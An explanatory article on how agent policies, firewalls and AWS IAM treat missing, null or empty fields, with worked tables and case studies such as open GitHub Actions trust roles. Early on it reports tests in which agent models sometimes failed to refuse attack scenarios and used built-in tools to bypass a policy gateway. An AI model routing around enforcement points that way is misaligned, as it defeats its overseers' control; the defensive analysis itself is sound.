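# What AI agent policies allow when a field is missing or empty

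## What it means to leave a field out of a policy

An agent policy is a file that sets out which tools, servers and network hosts an AI agent may use. Its omission default is what the software does when the author leaves out a field, a rule or the whole file. Some programs treat the omission as a refusal, while others treat it as permission for everything. The file itself does not show which default applies.

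An AI agent is a language model that can act through software as well as write text. In the usual arrangement, as *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes it, a user sends a message to a program called the runtime, which forwards the conversation to the model. The model then requests particular functions, and the runtime runs them against files, command shells or web services. Each request, known as a tool call, names a function and supplies its arguments. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to servers that offer tools. The sample call in *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that covers them, contains the tool name `get_weather` and one argument, the location "New York". By design, the model chooses which tool to call and when.

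Models vary in how reliably they refuse bad calls. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, and refusal rates among the fully evaluated models ranged from 38% to 100%. This is why the policy sits outside the model. It usually contains an allowlist (what the agent may use, with everything else refused), a denylist (what it may not use, with everything else permitted), or both.

Two components apply the policy. The policy decision point evaluates a request against the policy and returns allow or deny, and the enforcement point requests that decision and carries it out. In the draft *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), the enforcement point is typically a gateway between the agent and the tool server, or the server itself. When it is a gateway, the agent sends its tool call there, and the gateway requests a decision and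 forwards the call to the server only if the decision is allow. The policy applies only to calls that pass through the enforcement point. When Kodathala left two runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on alongside a gateway, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request it could deny.

Most defaults for missing fields are harmless. In Tulshibagwale and Olivier's draft, a tool description may leave out the `action` field. The enforcement point then uses the tool's own name, and nobody gains access as a result. Leaving out a field is riskier when the field was meant to impose a restriction.

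### Four places where something can be missing

The whole policy may be missing, because nobody wrote one or because the program looked in the wrong folder. What happens then depends on which other policies exist. Kodathala's gateway gives a user's policy precedence over the workspace's, and the workspace's precedence over a conservative built-in default, so if the user's file is deleted, one of the other two applies. The effective policy is what the agent may do after defaults, merging and precedence are applied, and it can differ a good deal from any one file. A system fails closed if it refuses an action when the policy is missing, broken or impossible to evaluate, and fails open if it permits the action. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a paper about a decision point for agents, applies the same terms to a client that gets no answer and either refuses the call (fail-closed) or lets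 it run (fail-open).

When no rule in a policy matches a request, the engine applies its default effect. In the aiAuthZ gateway, a tool that the policy does not mention gets the default, which is deny in the shipped configuration. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a policy language with a field for this default, `defaultBehavior`. The paper's example sets it to a value whose name abbreviates "explicit permission, implicit prohibition". A reader can see the default effect in the policy file without opening a manual, unless that field is also missing.

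A rule can also match but lack a field. For example, it might cover the right agent but have no list of hosts. Most problems with lists start with this case, and most of the rest of this section is about it.

Finally, a policy may be complete but the request may lack an attribute that it tests. An attribute is a fact about a request, such as the amount of a refund or the caller's team. Suppose a rule permits refunds below $100 and a call arrives with no amount. The call may still be well formed, because *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard for the messages between enforcement and decision points, makes additional attributes optional. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), a Java framework that tests recorded agent runs before a release, compares a parameter with its permitted values only if the parameter has a value. A call that omits the parameter therefore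 passes the comparison, unless the policy's author has separately marked the parameter as required.

### Absent, null, empty, wildcard, misspelled

A policy field such as `allowed_tools` is absent if its key does not appear in the policy. It is empty if the key is there but its list has no entries, written `[]`. It is null if the key is set to an explicit "no value". A wildcard, usually an asterisk, is an entry that stands for every tool. If somebody types `alowed_tools` by mistake, the policy has an unknown key, which is a field name that the system does not recognise and may reject, warn about or ignore. A program that ignores the unknown key treats `allowed_tools` as absent, even if the author listed tools under the misspelled name.

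Null is the state that people create without noticing. Many policy files use YAML, a text format in which a key, a colon and a value make up an entry. Under the schema that the YAML specification recommends as a default, a key with nothing after the colon has the value null. Ben-Kiki, Evans and Ingerson (2005), in *Null Language-Independent Type for YAML™ Version 1.1*, added that such an entry is valid and different from not having the key. Here is how an ordinary edit produces one:

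```yaml
# before
allowed_tools:
  - read_file

# after someone deletes the last entry
allowed_tools:
```

The author meant to leave an empty list and has left a null.

The format distinguishes between absent, null and empty fields, but the program that reads the file often doesn't. In Python, the usual way to look up an optional key returns `None` whether the key is missing or null, and the usual test for whether a list contains anything gives the same result for `None` and `[]`. Two ordinary lines of code can therefore treat all three states as the same. StrictYAML, a Python library, can read the single line `a:` as `None`, an empty dictionary or an empty list, depending on the programmer's schema, so a reader can't tell from the policy file alone which value the program will get.

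A wildcard and an absent field may permit the same tools, but a wildcard shows that someone chose to allow all of them, while an absent field could be a choice or an oversight. In both cases, the permitted tools can change without an edit to the policy, because the Model Context Protocol lets a server change its tools over time. An agent with three tools today may have four next week.

### One allowlist, three readings

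Suppose an agent has three tools: `read_file`, `send_email` and `run_shell`. The policy has one field, `allowed_tools`, and no other rule applies. There are three common ways to read the field when it has no entries:

- the split reading, in which absent means all and empty means none;
- the permissive reading, in which both mean all;
- the strict reading, in which both mean none.

Vendors have not agreed on what a missing field means, and the coding agents Claude Code and Cline interpret it in opposite ways. The table shows how many tools the agent may use in each state, assuming that the program supports wildcards and ignores unknown keys.

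| State of the field | Split | Permissive | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Null | 3 or 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Empty: `[]` | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| `[read_file]` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `[read_file, send_email]` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wildcard: `["*"]` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Misspelled key: `alowed_tools: [read_file]` | 3 | 3 | 0 |

All three readings give the same result whenever the list has at least one entry, so a developer can use a product for months without learning which reading it follows.

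In the permissive column, an administrator can expand the agent's access while trying to reduce it. Deleting `send_email` from the two-entry list reduces the number of permitted tools from two to one. Deleting `read_file`, the last entry, then raises the number to three. The agent can now run shell commands, which were never on the list.

That jump suggests a monotonicity test, which requires that removing an entry from an allowlist never permit more. If P(L) is the set of tools that a list L permits, and L′ is what remains of L after some deletions, then P(L′) must be a subset of P(L). Suppose that a list with one entry permits just that one tool. Deleting `read_file` from `[read_file]` leaves an empty list, so an empty list may permit nothing except `read_file`. By the same reasoning, starting from `[send_email]`, it may permit nothing except `send_email`. No tool meets both conditions,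 so an empty allowlist must permit nothing, and the permissive reading fails the test.

The split reading passes the test, but by less than the table suggests, because the test covers only deleted entries and people also delete whole fields. Removing the line `allowed_tools: [read_file]` raises the number of permitted tools from one to three. The YAML edit above can do the same, since deleting the last entry leaves a null, and a program that treats null as absent permits three tools, while one that treats it as empty permits none. Software that drops empty lists when it rewrites the settings file would have the same effect as deleting the field. Only the strict reading permits no tools in all of these cases.

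There is still a reasonable case for "absent means all". When a developer adds a new restriction field to an existing product, every policy file already in use lacks that field, so under the strict reading an upgrade would cut all of those agents off from their tools. A new user's agent would also be unable to do anything until somebody wrote a list. These arguments lend much less support to treating `[]` as "all", since somebody had to write the empty list.

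In Gupta's framework, the algorithm reports a tool as not allowed only if the allowlist is non-empty and the tool is not in it. Gupta confirms in the text that an empty allowlist imposes no restriction. Without the non-empty condition, an empty allowlist would cause the program to reject every tool call. The choice is defensible in a test suite, because some of Gupta's 55 test cases are about the order of calls, and someone who wants to test only the order needs a way to leave the tools unrestricted. But if the allowlist is left empty by mistake, a test can pass when it should have failed. If a live gateway used the same condition, the same mistake could let through a tool call that should have been blocked.

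The word "monotonic" already has a related meaning in access control research. Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems*, call a policy monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a better decision for the requester. Their concern is that a user could get in by withholding an unfavourable attribute. The allowlist test instead removes part of the policy and keeps the request the same, so a system can pass one test and fail the other. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, had earlier compared policy languages by how their decisions behave when requests get larger and when policies grow.

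### Why an omitted denylist always permits

Denylists don't have this ambiguity, because a denylist removes tools the agent could otherwise use, and an empty one removes nothing. Gupta's algorithm needs no special condition for this case, since it rejects a call if the tool is in the list of forbidden tools, and an empty list contains no tools.

An empty denylist must permit all three tools. If a cautious designer made it refuse them all, adding `run_shell` to the list would permit the other two, so banning one tool would give the agent two new ones. That would fail the mirror image of the monotonicity test, which is that adding an entry to a denylist must never permit more. An absent denylist also permits all three, because there is nothing to subtract. Any protection the agent has must then come from some other rule.

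Misspellings follow the same pattern. The Model Context Protocol recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive, so a policy entry `Run_Shell` normally won't match the tool `run_shell`. On an allowlist, this mistake blocks a tool that the author wanted to allow, and the agent's user soon notices. The same mistake on a denylist leaves the shell available while everything appears to work.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is "fail-safe defaults", which it credits to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The default is no access, and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which access is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for this. The first is that some objects in a large system will get too little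 thought, and it is safer to deny access to those by default. The second is that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse access, which people quickly detect, while a mistake in one that explicitly excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

The second reason probably applies a little less strongly to agents, because refusals are less conspicuous than they were in 1975. A person who is refused access to a file complains, but when an agent's call fails, the error may go to the model first. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. It also allows them to pass on protocol errors, which is how Kodathala's gateway delivers a denial. The model may then try another tool, and the user may see only a slower or worse result. A refusal still produces an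 error that someone can find in a log, whereas a call that the policy should have stopped succeeds like any other.

Saltzer and Schroeder called a violation of their principles a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design carefully, rather than a breach of an absolute rule. It seems about right to treat "absent means all" the same way.

### A custody policy in which null and empty are opposites

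Ripple sells software that institutions use to hold digital assets. Ripple says its policies let customers enforce spending limits and require several people to approve a high-value transaction. Each policy may have a `workflow` field, an ordered list of approval steps. According to Ripple's reference for policy fields, the system automatically approves matching requests if `workflow` is omitted or null, but rejects them if it is an empty list. Replacing `[]` with `null` looks like routine cleanup, but it changes the policy from rejecting every matching request to approving them all automatically.

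Workflow steps are requirements rather than permissions, so the allowlist test does not carry over directly. Logically, a request with no steps to complete has completed all of them and ought to pass. Ripple lets the request pass when the list of steps is absent, but not when it is empty. The reference page documents this choice clearly and includes the empty workflow in a table of common mistakes, which suggests that customers do make this one.

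The other optional fields on the page have their own defaults. A policy without `intentTypes` can match every type of request, and one without `condition` behaves as if the condition were always true. Omitting `intentOrigin` instead narrows the policy, which then matches only requests that a user has signed. A policy that contains only the required fields therefore automatically approves every user-signed request in its scope, provided that no higher-ranked policy also matches. If no policy matches, the same request cannot execute. Requests can also lack optional parts, and according to the page, a condition may fail to evaluate if it refers to such a part without first checking that it exists.

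## Firewalls: empty rule lists, implied rules and the measured errors

Firewall vendors had to decide what an empty list means long before anyone wrote a policy for an AI agent, and their products also handle it differently. A firewall's packet filter reads the header of each network packet, which gives the source and destination addresses, the protocol and usually a port number (which identifies a service, such as 23 for Telnet, used for remote login). It then lets the packet through or drops it.

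### How a packet filter reads its rules

A packet filter checks each packet against a list of rules in order. In Linux, this list is called a chain, and the *packet filtering HOWTO* describes it as a checklist. If a packet matches the first rule, the kernel applies that rule; otherwise it moves on to the next. When no rules are left, the kernel applies the chain's policy, which is its default effect. Cisco's routers and switches use access control lists, which also stop at the first match, so any lines below one that permits everything have no effect.

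If a rule leaves out a criterion, that criterion usually matches anything. In *iptables(8)*, the manual for a Linux firewall tool, a rule without a protocol matches all protocols, and a rule without an interface (a network connection on the machine) matches packets from any interface. An accept rule with no interface may therefore let in packets from the internet as well as from the office network, while a drop rule with no interface drops too many packets, and somebody will probably complain. A rule that lacks a target, the part that specifies what to do with the packet, only increases a counter, so a rule meant to drop packets doesn't drop any.

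Some omissions make a rule narrower. An address in a Cisco rule normally comes with a wildcard mask, which sets the bits of the address that the software compares. If the mask is missing, the software compares every bit, according to Cisco's *IP Access List Overview* (2006), so someone who types `permit 192.0.2.0` to allow a network of 256 addresses has permitted only one. In nftables, the newer Linux packet filter, a table without an address family applies only to IPv4, according to Arch Linux's *NFT(8)*. Drop rules in such a table do not restrict IPv6 traffic.

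Packets can lack fields too. A network may split a large packet into fragments, and only the first fragment carries the port numbers. According to Cisco's *IPv4 ACLs*, a guide for switches, a permit entry that tests a port matches a later fragment if the addresses and protocol fit, whatever the port might have been, but a deny entry that tests a port never matches one. Both rules make the switch more likely to let the fragment through, although it drops fragments in the case of some TCP rules. In iptables, a rule that tests a port matches no later fragment, whether the rule accepts or drops, so whether the fragment passes depends on another rule or the chain's policy.

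### The same interface with no list, an empty list and one line

A Cisco access list does nothing until an administrator applies it, usually by naming it in an interface's settings. If the named list does not exist or has no entries, all packets pass. Once the list has at least one entry, an unwritten rule at the end denies every packet that no entry matches.

Suppose the hosts 192.0.2.10, 192.0.2.20 and 192.0.2.30 send packets to an interface. The table shows how many of these hosts get through, assuming no other filter applies. For comparison, it includes an nftables chain, whose policy the administrator can set to accept or drop.

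| State of the interface | Cisco list | nftables, policy accept | nftables, policy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list or chain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| List or chain with no entries | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One line, permitting 192.0.2.10 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One line, denying 192.0.2.10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the Cisco column, permitting one host blocks the other two, and deleting that permission lets all three in. This is the permissive reading of an empty allowlist, and it fails the monotonicity test. An administrator who writes only a deny line for one host also blocks all three, so Cisco tells its customers that every list needs at least one permit statement. Both nftables columns pass the test because the policy stays the same whether or not the chain has any rules. But the policy belongs to the chain, so deleting the chain also removes the policy.

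An interface can easily end up with a list that is empty or missing. The administrator may misspell the list's name when applying it. Numbered lists are riskier because, as Cisco warns, trying to delete one entry deletes the entire list. If the interface still refers to that number, an administrator trying to remove one permission removes all of the list's restrictions. Administrators can delete single entries from named lists, which are newer.

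Even people who know the equipment can misremember how it treats a deleted access list. In *New ACL behavior?*, a post on Cisco's support forum, Schmitt described a test on a Catalyst 9500 switch with an access list that blocked pings between two addresses. All five test pings failed. Schmitt then deleted the list but left its name on the interface, expecting the switch to deny everything. Instead, all five pings got through. Early versions of Cisco's software apparently did deny everything in this situation.

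The change from allowing all traffic to allowing almost none can also happen in the middle of an edit. If an administrator applies a list before writing it, the first line takes effect as soon as they enter it, along with the implicit deny, which may cut off the connection they are using. Cisco therefore advises writing the list before applying it.

Cisco's VLAN maps, which filter traffic inside a virtual local network, switch defaults in the same way, but separately for each type of packet. If a map has a match clause for IP packets and none for other packets, it drops any IP packet that matches nothing and forwards all non-IP packets. Adding a clause for non-IP packets makes the map drop any non-IP packet that doesn't match it.

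If the same switches run out of hardware space for access lists, they fail closed and drop all packets on the interface, even though a list that does not exist blocks nothing.

### Default policies on Linux

The main chains in iptables start with a policy of accept, and so does a new base chain in nftables (a chain that receives packets directly from the network) unless its author sets another policy. Oracle's *About Hooks and Chains* calls it good practice to set the policy to drop. The security company Tenable has an audit check for Amazon Linux 2 that requires a drop policy, on the grounds that acceptable uses are easier to list than unacceptable ones. The check also warns that changing firewall settings over a network connection can lock the administrator out.

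A better argument than convenience for defaulting to accept is that some chains only observe traffic. A packet may pass through several base chains, and it gets through only if no rule or policy in any of them drops it. An example in the nftables manual creates a base chain without specifying a policy and adds one rule that counts incoming packets. If the default were drop, adding that counter would cut off all incoming traffic, even if another chain accepted it. However, nftables cannot determine from an empty chain whether its author wanted to observe packets or restrict them.

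Clearing the rules has opposite effects in the two tools. Flushing a chain in iptables deletes its rules but keeps its policy, so a chain with a drop policy then blocks everything. The nftables command `flush ruleset` also deletes the chains and tables, and the kernel then accepts any valid packet. An administrator who moves from iptables to nftables and still flushes first could therefore expose the machine.

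nftables shows a chain's default policy when it prints the chain. Cisco's implicit deny is not shown, and on most platforms the software counts only packets blocked by an explicit deny statement, so Cisco recommends writing out the final deny. In IP Infusion's *Access Control Lists Configurations*, the printed list ends with the line "default deny-all". Printing the default seems an easy improvement for any policy format, since readers no longer have to remember it.

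### Rules that the administrator did not write

Deleting every visible rule from a Check Point firewall doesn't remove every permission. Check Point's *Implied Rules* explains that each access control policy contains, by default, predefined rules that let the firewall's own components communicate. Administrators view these rules in a separate window opened from a menu. Tenable's *3.9 Review and Log Implied Rules*, another audit check, recommends explicit rules instead because they make a policy easier to review. It adds that the firewall doesn't log implied rules unless someone turns logging on.

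Stormshield, another firewall vendor, has a similar feature. According to its *Implicit rules*, the filter menu does not contain all the rules that the firewall applies, and an administrator's rule may never take effect because an implicit rule contradicts it. Stormshield recommends disabling every implicit filtering rule except one that firewall clusters need. Here too, the administrator must write replacement rules to avoid losing access to the firewall.

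Check Point's older implied rules allowed much more than internal communication. In FireWall-1 version 4.0 and earlier, checkboxes that were on by default allowed traffic from anywhere to anywhere for DNS, which translates domain names into addresses, and ICMP, the protocol behind ping. An old FAQ on PhoneBoy, a blog that covers Check Point products, suggests that administrators couldn't see all the implied rules until version NG, which came after 4.1.

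### Wool's two studies

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) measured how often such settings survived in working firewalls. It checked 37 FireWall-1 rule sets from 2000 and 2001 for 12 errors, three of which were the implied rules for DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP, and ICMP. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% allowed both "Any" service on inbound rules and insecure access to the firewall itself.

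More complicated rule sets had more errors. Wool measured complexity as

RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

where objects are named sets of addresses, i is the number of interfaces, and the last term is the number of pairs of interfaces. The expected number of errors was about ln(RC) + 1.5, or roughly eight for a complexity of 1,000. None of the highly complex rule sets was well configured.

In version 4.1 of FireWall-1, Check Point turned the three checkboxes off by default and added a setup wizard that wrote two protective rules, one to hide the firewall from outsiders and one to drop traffic for Windows file and printer sharing. Accepting all these defaults would have avoided five errors. The average fell by about half that, from 9.63 errors in the older versions to 7.17 in 4.1 and later. Wool suggests that upgraded rule sets probably kept their old settings, so the new defaults helped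 only people who started a new policy. The comparison is weak because, judging by Wool's percentages, only eight of the 37 rule sets came from the older versions, and those eight may also have been more complex.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the exercise with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005. This time the rule sets came from two vendors, with 54 from Check Point and 30 from Cisco's PIX firewalls. The list of errors grew to 36, all of which could occur on either vendor's product. More than 80% of the firewalls let over 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, more than 60% had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and 42% let Windows file and printer sharing in from outside.

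PIX firewalls have a separate rule list for each interface, so Wool needed a new measure of complexity, FC. For PIX, FC was the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for boilerplate. For Check Point, it was the number of rules multiplied by the number of interfaces, plus the number of objects. Interfaces count for much more in FC than in the old measure. In a firewall with 79 rules (the Check Point median), going from three interfaces to 12 adds 63 points to the old measure and 711 to FC. The number of errors was roughly 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10, which gives 14 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

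The PIX firewalls had a median of six errors, compared with 14 for Check Point. They were also simpler, but at equal complexity they still had about five fewer errors. Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, the longer technical report on the same data, suggested that PIX was harder to use, which encouraged administrators to keep their configurations small. This explanation is a guess. PIX's advantage disappeared in its largest configurations, although there were only five of those.

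The percentages probably overstate how badly the average firewall was configured. Wool obtained the rule sets from organisations that had paid for an audit or analysis software, and acknowledged that this may have biased the samples towards badly configured firewalls. The newest rule set is also more than 20 years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to firewalls now.

In the 2010 study, newer software versions had no fewer errors, for either vendor. This is compatible with the 2004 result, because Wool had changed what was being measured. Wool attributed the earlier improvement to global options with better defaults in version 4.1, whereas all 36 errors on the new list depended on rules that users wrote explicitly. There is no reason to expect better defaults to fix a rule that somebody wrote too broadly. Wool put the number of 2004 errors that depended on such options at eight, which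 is hard to reconcile with the 2004 article, where the changes in version 4.1 account for only five, but the two results are compatible with either count.

### How many of these errors were omissions

Wool counted the rule sets that broke common security guidelines, but Wool had no record of why anyone had written a particular rule. Learning this would take interviews or usability experiments with administrators. Some of the errors almost certainly involved a choice, but others could have arisen without one.

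| Error | Study | Could a default or an omission produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| DNS or ICMP from anywhere to anywhere (three errors) | 2004 | Yes, through checkboxes that were on by default up to version 4.0 |
| No rule to hide the firewall | 2004 | Yes, if the author leaves the rule out |
| All TCP ports open (three errors) | 2010 | Yes on PIX, if the author leaves out the port |
| Outbound rules with destination "Any" | 2004 | Probably not, since companies usually want to give staff internet access |
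| Outbound email from more than 256 addresses | 2010 | Unclear, and it may suit a small company |
| Any service to any destination | 2010 | Unclear, since "Any" may be a choice or a value nobody changed |

An outbound rule with destination "Any" can be partly deliberate and partly a mistake. An administrator who wants the company's staff to reach the whole internet permits "Any" as the destination. But most of the firewalls had a third interface, typically for the company's public servers, and "Any" covered those servers too, so the rule allowed more than the administrator intended.

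Most of the errors that a default or an omission could most easily explain were uncommon. In 2004, the three rarest of the 12 errors were the two DNS rules and the missing rule to hide the firewall, but the ICMP rule appeared in more than half of the firewalls. By then, most of the rule sets came from version 4.1 or later, so the better defaults may already have made these errors less common.

The most direct evidence about an omitted field comes from PIX firewalls. Wool wrote that inbound access on all TCP ports often resulted from leaving out the port number, which PIX treated as "all ports". The inbound, outbound and internal versions of this error were the three rarest of the 36, but they may be more common than that ranking suggests. Only 30 of the 84 firewalls were PIX, so if every case came from PIX, the rate there would be 2.8 times the overall rate. Wool separately counted firewalls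 that opened more than 2,000 TCP ports, and explained that this usually came from a rule permitting all TCP ports with a few deny rules in front of it. On PIX, that permit rule could also be one with the port left out. The outbound version of the 2,000-port error was the eighth most common of the 36.

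## AWS identity policies: conditions that pass when a value is missing

On a PIX firewall, a permit rule without a port opened every TCP port. Access policies in Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, have a similar weakness, even though AWS denies every request by default. Customers write these policies in Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that controls whether a person or program may perform an operation such as reading a file or deleting a database.

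### How IAM reaches a decision

An IAM policy consists of statements. Each statement has an effect, either Allow or Deny, and lists the actions and resources it covers. It may also have a condition that tests attributes of the request, such as the caller's network address or a tag on the caller's account. AWS calls the name of such an attribute a condition key.

According to AWS, IAM denies every request by default and permits one only if an allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* calls a refusal "implicit" when no statement matched and "explicit" when a deny statement caused it. Adding an allow statement can reverse an implicit deny but never an explicit one.

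If A is the set of requests that match at least one allow statement, and D is the set that match at least one deny statement, IAM permits A \ D, the requests in A but not in D. The order of the statements does not matter, unlike the order of rules in a firewall. Without any statements, A is empty and an ordinary user can do nothing. Deleting an allow statement cannot add requests to A, so IAM passes the monotonicity test for whole statements.

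Deleting only the condition from a statement that allows access can let more people in. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* describes the condition as optional, and a statement without one matches every request for the actions and resources it lists. Suppose three employees share a policy that allows them to delete backups if they have the tag `admin`, and only one of them has it. If somebody removes the whole statement, none of them can delete backups, but if only the condition is removed, all three can. The default deny doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to requests that no statement allows.

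In a deny statement, a missing condition makes IAM refuse too much instead.

### What each operator returns when the key is missing

A policy can also contain a condition that tests a key the request doesn't have. The result then depends on the condition's operator, which specifies the comparison. `StringEquals` requires the value to equal one in the policy, and `StringNotEquals` requires it to differ. Adding `IfExists` to an operator limits the comparison to requests that have the key. The prefixes `ForAllValues` and `ForAnyValue` are for keys that can hold several values, such as the tags in a request. `Null` tests only whether the key is missing (`true`) or present (`false`).

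The table draws on two AWS sources, the condition operators page in *IAM JSON policy elements* and *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys*. It covers the case where the request lacks the key and everything else in the statement matches.

| Condition | Result | In an allow statement | In a deny statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| `StringEquals` | False | Does not allow | Does not deny |
| `StringNotEquals` | True | Allows | Denies |
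| `StringEqualsIfExists` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `ForAllValues:StringNotEquals` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `ForAnyValue:StringEquals` | False | Does not allow | Does not deny |
| `Null` set to `true` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `Null` set to `false` | False | Does not allow | Does not deny |

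False is the cautious result in an allow statement, and true is the cautious result in a deny statement. No operator is cautious in both. (Cedar, Amazon's later policy language, treats a reference to a missing attribute as an error instead.)

Suppose a company tags each worker with a team, and a new contractor has no tag yet. An allow statement that requires the team to equal `finance` doesn't let the contractor into the finance files, and a deny statement for everyone whose team does not equal `finance` blocks them. But statements meant to exclude the team `contractors` fail. An allow statement for anyone whose team does not equal `contractors` lets the untagged contractor in, and a deny statement for anyone whose team equals `contractors` doesn't stop them. The safe statements name the team that should have access, as an allowlist does.

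Two policies that look equivalent can treat the same request differently when a value is missing. One of AWS's examples allows certain operations only if the caller's temporary credentials were issued in 2020 or later. A long-term access key has no issue time, so the condition is false and IAM refuses the request. An administrator might rewrite this policy as a broad allow statement plus a deny statement for credentials issued before 2020. The deny condition would also be false for the long-term key, so IAM would allow the request, even though the key could be older than any of the temporary credentials.

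`IfExists` is useful when a key applies to only some of the resources in a request. In another of AWS's examples, a policy is meant to let a user launch only certain types of virtual machine. Launching one also involves a disk image, a key pair and other resources, and IAM evaluates the statement against each of them. A disk image has no machine type, so `StringLike`, which works like `StringEquals` but accepts wildcards, returns false, and the user cannot launch anything. AWS's solution is `StringLikeIfExists`, which passes when the key is missing. The key is missing here because it doesn't apply, but the operator would also pass if the value were merely unknown. AWS also gives an example that uses `IfExists` for both the source address and the private network of a request, so a request with neither key passes.

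`ForAllValues` passes when a request has no tags because none of its tags are missing from the approved list. The operator also returns true if the key is present but its value is empty. AWS warns that this can be too permissive in an allow statement and recommends adding `Null` set to `false`, which requires the key to be present. It also advises against using `ForAllValues` or `ForAnyValue` with a key that holds only one value.

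AWS doesn't always follow its own advice. On its page about condition operators, an allow statement for a logging service applies to any caller and uses `ForAllValues` without the `Null` check. The accompanying table shows that a request without the key matches. This may be harmless if every real request of that type has the key, but a customer could copy the pattern for a type of request that doesn't.

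The same page has a more confusing example, a deny statement with `ForAllValues:StringNotLike`. Its table lists a missing key as "No match", which contradicts the rule that `ForAllValues` returns true for a missing key. The other two rows also give the reverse of what the operator's definition implies, so the table is probably wrong and the rule right. AWS's *Multivalued context key examples* supports this by repeating the rule for a deny statement. Anyone who relies on such a statement can check how it behaves by testing it with a request that lacks the key.

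### A role that every GitHub repository can assume

The best-documented failure of this kind involves GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for a code repository, such as deploying a new version of a program to AWS. Since 2021, a job has been able to get AWS credentials without storing a long-term key:

1. GitHub gives the job a signed token in the format of OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity. The token contains claims, which include the subject (`sub`), typically a repository and branch, and the audience (`aud`), the intended recipient.
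2. The job sends the token to AWS and asks to assume a role, which is a set of permissions that a caller can use temporarily.
3. AWS verifies GitHub's signature and evaluates the role's trust policy, which specifies who may assume the role.
4. If the policy allows it, AWS returns temporary credentials.

A suitable condition in the trust policy tests both claims. With the key names and punctuation simplified, it looks like this:

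```
StringEquals
  aud = sts.amazonaws.com
  sub = repo:example-org/website:ref:refs/heads/main
```

Only the `sub` line identifies the repository. The audience is normally the same for everyone who connects GitHub Actions to AWS, and the issuer is the same for all GitHub customers. Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023) explains that without the `sub` line, a job in any GitHub repository can assume the role. An attacker needs only a repository and the role's identifier, which consists mainly of an account number and the role's name.

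If the policy had the `sub` line and a token arrived without a subject, `StringEquals` would return false and AWS would refuse the request. Without that line, AWS permits the request because the policy doesn't test the subject.

The condition was easy to leave out. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover*, a report on research from April 2023, says that AWS's setup process generated a trust policy that tested only the audience. A warning about the missing condition appeared when the customer chose to edit the policy. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* adds that the setup wizard had no field for a repository, and that one of the top search results for instructions contained the mistake.

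In one case, the author had written the line, but it was missing from the effective policy. Datadog's researchers found that they could assume a role belonging to the UK's Government Digital Service, which had defined it in Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. The file had two blocks named `StringEquals`, first one for the subject and then one for the audience. When a name appears twice, Terraform keeps only the last block, so it silently discarded the subject test. If the blocks had been in the other order, Terraform would have discarded the audience test, and the role would still have been limited to the right repository.

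The role could read and change every repository in the account's code storage, including copies of private ones. The Government Digital Service fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report and found no sign of exploitation in its logs. It said the copies were only backups, so an attacker could not have changed its live applications immediately, but restoring from a tampered backup might have changed them. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, later published a security bulletin and began work on a warning for duplicate names.

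### How many such roles researchers found

Several teams looked for these roles in 2023, using similar methods. They searched public GitHub Actions workflow files for AWS role identifiers, then tried to assume each role from a repository unrelated to the role's owner. If AWS returned credentials, the role was vulnerable.

Datadog collected more than 500 roles from over 275 AWS accounts. Its article says only that "a number of" them were vulnerable, but *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2024), a talk by a Datadog researcher, puts the number at dozens. Rezonate tested about 1,500 AWS roles and Google Cloud service accounts and found that dozens had no condition on the subject, which suggests a rate of a few percent.

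In *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, Rijal, Nipper and Emek describe a search by the security team at the dating app Tinder. They expected to find one or two vulnerable roles but found several organisations with the problem in the first few hours. One was AWS itself. Several roles used by its public repositories were open to anyone, including one with "admin" in its name. Rijal and colleagues do not give a total.

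These searches covered only roles whose identifiers appeared in public files, so the rate among all roles could be different. A later study, *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026), gives some idea of how many roles they missed. It found 3,710 public workflows that used AWS roles, and 814 of them (22%) showed the role's identifier in plain text. The rest presumably used variables, as is recommended, and the people who wrote them may also have been more careful about trust policies.

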